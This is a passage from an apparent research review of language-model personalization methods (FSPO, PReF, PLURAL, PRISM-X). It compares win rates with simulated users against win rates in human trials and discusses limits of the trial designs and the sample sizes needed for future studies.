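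How the team built and judged the simulated data probably explains some of the drop. When a user's description did not settle a choice, a language model added details until it did. In a sample of pairs, this reduced the uncertainty of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly the change from a 67–33 split to a 97–3 split. A simulated user with a 97–3 split would repeat a choice 94% of the time, far more often than people do.

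The automated test also dropped comparisons in which the verdict changed with the order of the answers, and many of those were presumably close calls. Suppose 30% of comparisons are toss-ups and FSPO wins 76% of the rest. Its win rate is 76% if the test leaves out the toss-ups and 68% if people have to decide them. So an eight-point gap can appear even if simulated and real users have identical tastes.

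It is unclear how much of the 68% comes from personalization, because Singh and colleagues did not include the table's IPO model in the human trial. That model probably received no information about the user. If so, ordinary preference tuning produced about two thirds of FSPO's lead with simulated users. In PRISM-X, where people did compare pooled and personalized tuning, pooled tuning produced most of the gain.

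Two further choices limit what the trial can show about preference shift. The team regenerated simulated data when users disagreed too much, because some agreement helps the model apply what it learns from one user to another. The team also kept to practical questions, such as those about travel, and avoided questions about values. Groups may well disagree less on practical questions than on politics or family duties.

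### PReF and its 28 volunteers

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also report both kinds of result for one method, which they call PReF. It gives each user $i$ a reward that is a weighted sum of $J$ shared scores:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

The scores $\phi_j$ come from earlier users' choices, and a new user's choices determine only the weights $\lambda_{ij}$. If one score measures formality and another length, for example, a few comparisons may show that someone wants short, informal answers. The method can pick the questions that most reduce uncertainty.

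For the human trial, the scores came from simulated users with two traits each, such as liking concise answers. The 28 volunteers each judged 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 judgments to find the person's weights. In the other 15 pairs, volunteers chose between a personalized answer and GPT-4o's normal one, without knowing that the pairs were divided this way. They preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

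That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent judgements would give. If the extra width reflects differences between people, the within-person correlation was about 0.25 and the method worked much better for some volunteers than for others. The sample sizes calculated earlier using a correlation of 0.1 would then be too small for trials like this one.

In a separate test with PRISM prompts and simulated annotators, PReF won 80.2% of comparisons with unpersonalized answers after ten choices per user. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the simulated test used a smaller model. Shenfeld and colleagues also gave that model the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an ideal assistant, and the resulting answers won 61.9% of the time. In PRISM-X, however, people preferred the original model to the prompted one. The different instructions and models, and the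 short replies in PRISM-X, are more likely causes of this reversal than the use of simulated judges, since the simulated users in PRISM-X also ranked the prompted model last.

### Judges in India, Brazil and Japan

For the human evaluation of PLURAL, the dataset made from survey answers, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 people from named countries through Prolific, paid them $8 an hour and included attention checks. Each judge saw ten everyday dilemmas, each with two replies of at most 100 words in random order, and chose the reply more typical of values commonly held in their country.

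| PLURAL model compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% (31 judges) | 58% (40) | 71% (33) | 66% |
| Llama tuned on Community Alignment | 62% (37) | 52% (35) | | 57% |

The results for India and Japan are statistically significant, as is the overall result against the original Llama. The two results for Brazil and the overall lead over Community Alignment are not significant.

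People's judgments only partly matched the automated scores. In the automated test, tuning on PLURAL reduced the error more for Brazil than for Japan, but Japanese judges saw a much larger improvement than Brazilian judges did. Training on Community Alignment did not help for Brazil in the automated test, so the PLURAL model should have done clearly better there. Yet Brazilian judges found the two models' replies almost equally typical of their country, although 35 judges are too few to rule out a moderate lead for PLURAL.

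The win rates also come from 36 of the 900 dilemmas, those where the two models' automated scores differed most. The researchers chose these so that differences in values would be easy to see. This selection favours neither model in principle, but it makes any difference look larger than it would over all 900.

### Gains in simulation and gains with people

The next table compares the results. An empty cell means the studies described here give no comparable figure. For PRISM-X, the simulated users agreed closely with people on the overall ranking, but that agreement is a correlation, not a win rate. The last two rows come from Jian and Yang's benchmark of simulated shifts and show results for the small Qwen model with all three shifts at once.

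| Method | Compared with | Simulated or automated test | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO on PRISM | original Llama | | 58% |
| Personalized DPO on PRISM | original Llama | | 59% |
| Personalized DPO on PRISM | pooled DPO | | 51% |
| User details in the prompt | original Llama | | 43% |
| FSPO | original Llama | 83%, or 90% with a description | 68% |
| FSPO | supervised fine-tuning | | 72% |
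| PReF | unpersonalized answers | 80% | 67% |
| DPO on PLURAL, India | original Llama | error 27.7% lower | 72% |
| DPO on PLURAL, Japan | original Llama | error 15.7% lower | 71% |
| DPO on PLURAL, Brazil | original Llama | error 16–28% lower | 58% |
| Wasserstein DPO | plain DPO | accuracy 1.6 points higher | |
| TPO | plain DPO | accuracy 2.7 points higher | |

FSPO and PReF each did about 13 or 14 points worse with people than with simulated users, but kept a clear advantage. Two methods are too few to estimate how much other methods' results would drop, particularly because PReF's two tests used different baselines. Both methods also had large gains in simulation. The robust methods in the last two rows gain far less in simulation, so they could lose most of that gain with people, and the loss would be hard to detect.

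All the results from people come from study participants who used the models briefly. Prolific supplied all the participants except PReF's volunteers. Participants judged conversations in PRISM-X and single replies in the other trials. In PRISM-X, people's behaviour matched their stated preferences poorly. The model they wrote to first, or most, was their stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of rounds, compared with 25% by chance.

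### Robust methods and populations absent from training

None of these four trials tested a distributionally robust method, so none measured $\Delta_{\text{target}}$, the advantage of such a method over plain DPO in a population that supplied no training data. Other trials may have measured it. PRISM-X recruited only people whose choices were in the training data. PLURAL's judges had not answered the survey, but each model was trained on survey answers from the judges' country.

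The trials of FSPO and PReF come closer to testing robustness to a change of population, because both methods learned from simulated users and were then tested with real people who were absent from training. However, both models received choices from each person before the test, and a robust method has to work without them. Neither trial included plain DPO trained on the same data, so neither can show whether any improvement came from robustness to the new population or from better training in general.

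Researchers could use the design of PRISM-X to run the missing trial. They could tune one model with plain DPO and another with KL DPO on data that leave out one country, then have people from that country and from the training countries talk with both models. With four rounds per person and a within-person correlation of 0.1, about 100 people per population would be enough to detect a 58% win rate for the KL DPO model, which would match the pooled model's lead over the original. Detecting a 53% win rate would take about 700 people per population, and detecting a 51% win rate would take more than 6,000.
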